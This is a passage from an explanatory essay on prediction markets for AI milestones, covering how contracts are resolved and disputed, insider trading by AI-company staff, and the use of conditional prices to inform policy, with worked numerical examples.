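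A sponsor can reduce the problem by listing earlier milestones, which settle while money still has its usual value. Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is given those milestones would have to come from surveys such as *Conditional Trees*. Paying a pessimist in advance doesn't help much. She could take $100 now and return a larger sum later if humanity survives, but a bank loan offers the same deal, since she wouldn't repay that after an extinction either. An exchange that required collateral would also lock up the money she wanted to spend.

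### Who decides whether a milestone has happened

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do them within a year if it chose to. In February 2023, people tried to score the early forecasts but disagreed about what had happened. AI had beaten 99.8% of StarCraft II players but not the champions, and it was unclear whether that counted as beating "the best". Some thought language models didn't qualify for a sorting task because its wording described a particular kind of system. One person compared AI transcription with the best professionals, although the question asked about a typical human.

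One scorer counted ten tasks as achieved and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. The researchers' average squared error was initially 0.19 and rose to 0.21 after the scorer changed the rulings on StarCraft and on explaining a game. It would have been 0.24 if high-school essays had also counted as achieved. Answering 50% to every question gives 0.25, so changing three rulings would erase most of the researchers' advantage over that baseline.

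The word "feasible" also made scoring difficult. The median researcher gave a 90% chance that AI could beat people at Angry Birds within six years. The scorer counted this as a failure because no AI had publicly done so, but perhaps no major lab had tried.

Resolution rules can decide the result even when a market uses a benchmark, which looks more objective. The 2025 market *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, whose terms Accrue reproduces, used Chatbot Arena leaderboard scores with the "style control" display setting switched on. If two companies tied, the first in alphabetical order won, so Google would beat xAI. The rules for *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, shown on Polymarket Explorer, used alphabetical order only as a final tiebreaker. Such details matter more as a benchmark saturates, because the best models then have nearly equal scores. Organisers can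 also correct or replace test items, after which a score of 80% may no longer mean the same thing.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, two of the Clay Mathematics Institute's four routes to its $1 million prize allow such a force, but most mathematicians study the case without one. A contract on "AI solves Navier–Stokes" would have needed to specify which version of the problem it meant.

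It would also have needed a date. According to the Ukrainian news report *Неизвестная модель OpenAI решила математическую задачу, над которой работали почти 100 лет*, from 24tv.ua, a solution must be published, stand for two years and win general acceptance before the institute considers an award. OpenAI has said it isn't seeking the money. A contract on the proof could therefore have paid out in 2026, while one on the prize might never pay out.

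The best-documented disputes over money concern subjects other than AI. In June 2026, a student bought contracts that would pay if the company Strategy sold any bitcoin by 31 May. The company had sold some, but announced it on 1 June. As Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports, Polymarket then clarified that the news had to be out by the deadline, and the student lost $35,000. The same dispute could arise over Milestone A if an agent passes in December 2027 and the evaluators publish the score in January.

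Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that Kalshi leaves disputed outcomes to a staff member, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts go to such a vote, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, but in nearly one in five disputes over a year at least one voter had money on the outcome. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put trading in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million.

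When traders expect a dispute, the price mixes the chance of the event with guesses about the ruling, as a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* points out. Suppose that if A doesn't happen, there is a 20% chance that the judge will wrongly rule that it did, whether or not B happens. In a combinatorial market, this error spreads to forecasts that link A and B.

| State | True probability | Price, given the expected rulings |
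|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| A happens, B does not | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| B happens, A does not | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Neither happens | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The price of B is still correct at $0.40, but the price of A rises to $0.60 and P(B | A) falls from 0.7 to 0.6. All four states have the wrong price, even though B's definition is perfect and nobody is mistaken about AI. With 20 milestones, each of the 1,048,576 states includes an outcome for A, so one bad definition affects the price of every state. A lenient judge who rules on several milestones could also make them look more closely linked than they are.

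A careful contract names the grader, the benchmark version, the date that counts and a fallback source. If it is still unclear whether milestone A happened, cancelling every bet that involves A would cancel the bets on every state, because each state specifies whether A happens. The exchange could instead settle A at a fraction, say 0.6. If milestone B happens, "A and B" then pays $0.60 and "B without A" pays $0.40. The payments stay consistent, and the sponsor's maximum loss doesn't rise, but traders would still have to guess the fraction. AI judges might make rulings faster and more uniform, but they were far too generous in grading the Remote Labor Index.

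### Trading by people who already know

Employees of AI companies often know the outcome before other traders do. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that bet on OpenAI events. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company launched its browser. The timing suggests insider trading, but it doesn't prove who owned the accounts.

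In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches. His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who want accurate forecasts. The Google case shows how inside information can spread. Prosecutors say that most traders gave the eventual winner almost no chance when the engineer bet on him. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) describes users of a chat forum who spotted the account's large bets and told others to check them.

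The gain in accuracy from insiders' trades can disappear if other traders leave. Suppose B has a 40% chance of happening and a tenth of all orders come from people who know the outcome, while other traders are equally likely to buy or sell. To break even, a market maker has to sell contracts at $0.45 and buy them at $0.35. If half the orders come from insiders, those prices become $0.67 and $0.18. Few outsiders would accept them, so the insiders' share would rise further.

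An LMSR is less vulnerable because the sponsor takes the other side and can lose only a limited amount. An outsider who buys and holds also loses nothing if an insider trades after her, since her profit depends only on her own trade and the outcome. But if the insider trades first, an outsider who has spent a week researching B may have nothing left to earn. An insider may also hold back, for the strategic reasons described earlier, and leave the price wrong in the meantime.

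Accurate prices can also expose secrets. Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) makes this complaint about bets on military operations. Trades by insiders at an AI company could tip off rivals about a launch or reveal a decision to slow down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 because of concerns about safety and self-improvement. Anyone who knew beforehand could have sold contracts on several milestones.

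Some companies and exchanges have responded with bans. *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies Semafor asked in March 2026 had explicit rules on prediction markets, though OpenAI did. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar people who may hold confidential information or who can influence the outcome, according to Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). OpenAI's and Polymarket's rules would each exclude most people with direct knowledge of milestone B. Polymarket's ban on people who can influence the outcome also serves a separate purpose, since someone at OpenAI who had bet against B might be tempted to delay the report.

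In the example of the grader and the engineer, banning the engineer from trading keeps the market from reaching the full-information posterior. The opening table is 0.37 nats from that posterior. If the grader trades but the engineer may not, the market ends 0.12 nats away, about a third of the original distance.

Bans are also harder to enforce when contracts are linked. Suppose the engineer knows that B will happen but is barred from betting on it. Given B, the chance of A in the invented table rises from 0.50 to 0.875. With b = $100, she can expect to make $31.64 by buying A alone. To stop her, an exchange would have to bar OpenAI's staff from betting on any milestone correlated with OpenAI's work, which could be nearly all of them.

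A company could instead let its staff trade in an internal market, as Hewlett-Packard did for printer sales, and publish the prices after a delay. Employees would then be allowed to trade on what they know. But the company would control the release and might withhold prices it found embarrassing.

### Using conditional prices to choose a policy

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Ledyard gives the example of a software launch in the collection edited by Hahn and Tetlock. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of being ready on time, or 80% if managers add staff, and they will add staff whenever the market price implies a chance below 50%. If the price is below $0.50, traders expect managers to add staff, so they buy. If it is above $0.50, they expect no added staff, so they sell. The price therefore stays around $0.50, which matches neither the 30% chance nor the 80% chance.

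The remedy is to trade two conditional contracts, one on an on-time launch if managers add staff and one on an on-time launch if they don't. The prices can then settle at $0.80 and $0.30, and managers can compare the chances of launching on time under each choice. For AI milestones, a market could list a deliberate slowdown as an event. The AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "barring" a slowdown, but a planner would also want a forecast that assumes one happens.

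These prices show the effect of a decision only if the decision isn't also evidence about something else. Suppose a government is more likely to adopt a rule on AI training when progress is fast. The numbers below are invented and assume that fast and slow progress are equally likely.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of A with the rule | 0.70 | 0.05 |
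| Chance of A without it | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The rule makes A less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But if the government adopts it, progress is probably fast, so the correct price of A given the rule is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = $0.57. The correct price without the rule is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = $0.26. An official who compared the two prices would conclude that the rule more than doubles the chance of A, but imposing it regardless of the pace would cut that chance from 50% to 37.5%.

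The same doubt applies to an older use of conditional contracts. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Market had contracts on how each major Republican would do against Bill Clinton if nominated, which could have helped the party choose its strongest candidate. But a weak candidate might win the nomination only if he turned out to be unexpectedly popular, and his conditional price would then overstate how well he would do if the party simply picked him. In the same collection, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz treat separating correlation from causation as one of five open questions about prediction markets.

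A combinatorial market can help by including the hidden cause. If traders can also bet on the pace of progress, the official can compare 0.70 with 0.90 in the fast case and 0.05 with 0.10 in the slow one. This works only for causes that someone has listed and that a judge can check. Officials may also act on private information.

Choosing at random would eliminate the bias, because a coin flip gives no information about AI. A government could promise to decide by lottery in one case out of 20 and let the conditional bets stand only in that case. But the exchange would cancel the bets 95% of the time, so traders would earn on average a twentieth of the usual reward for getting the price right. Few governments would be willing to settle AI policy by lottery even that often.
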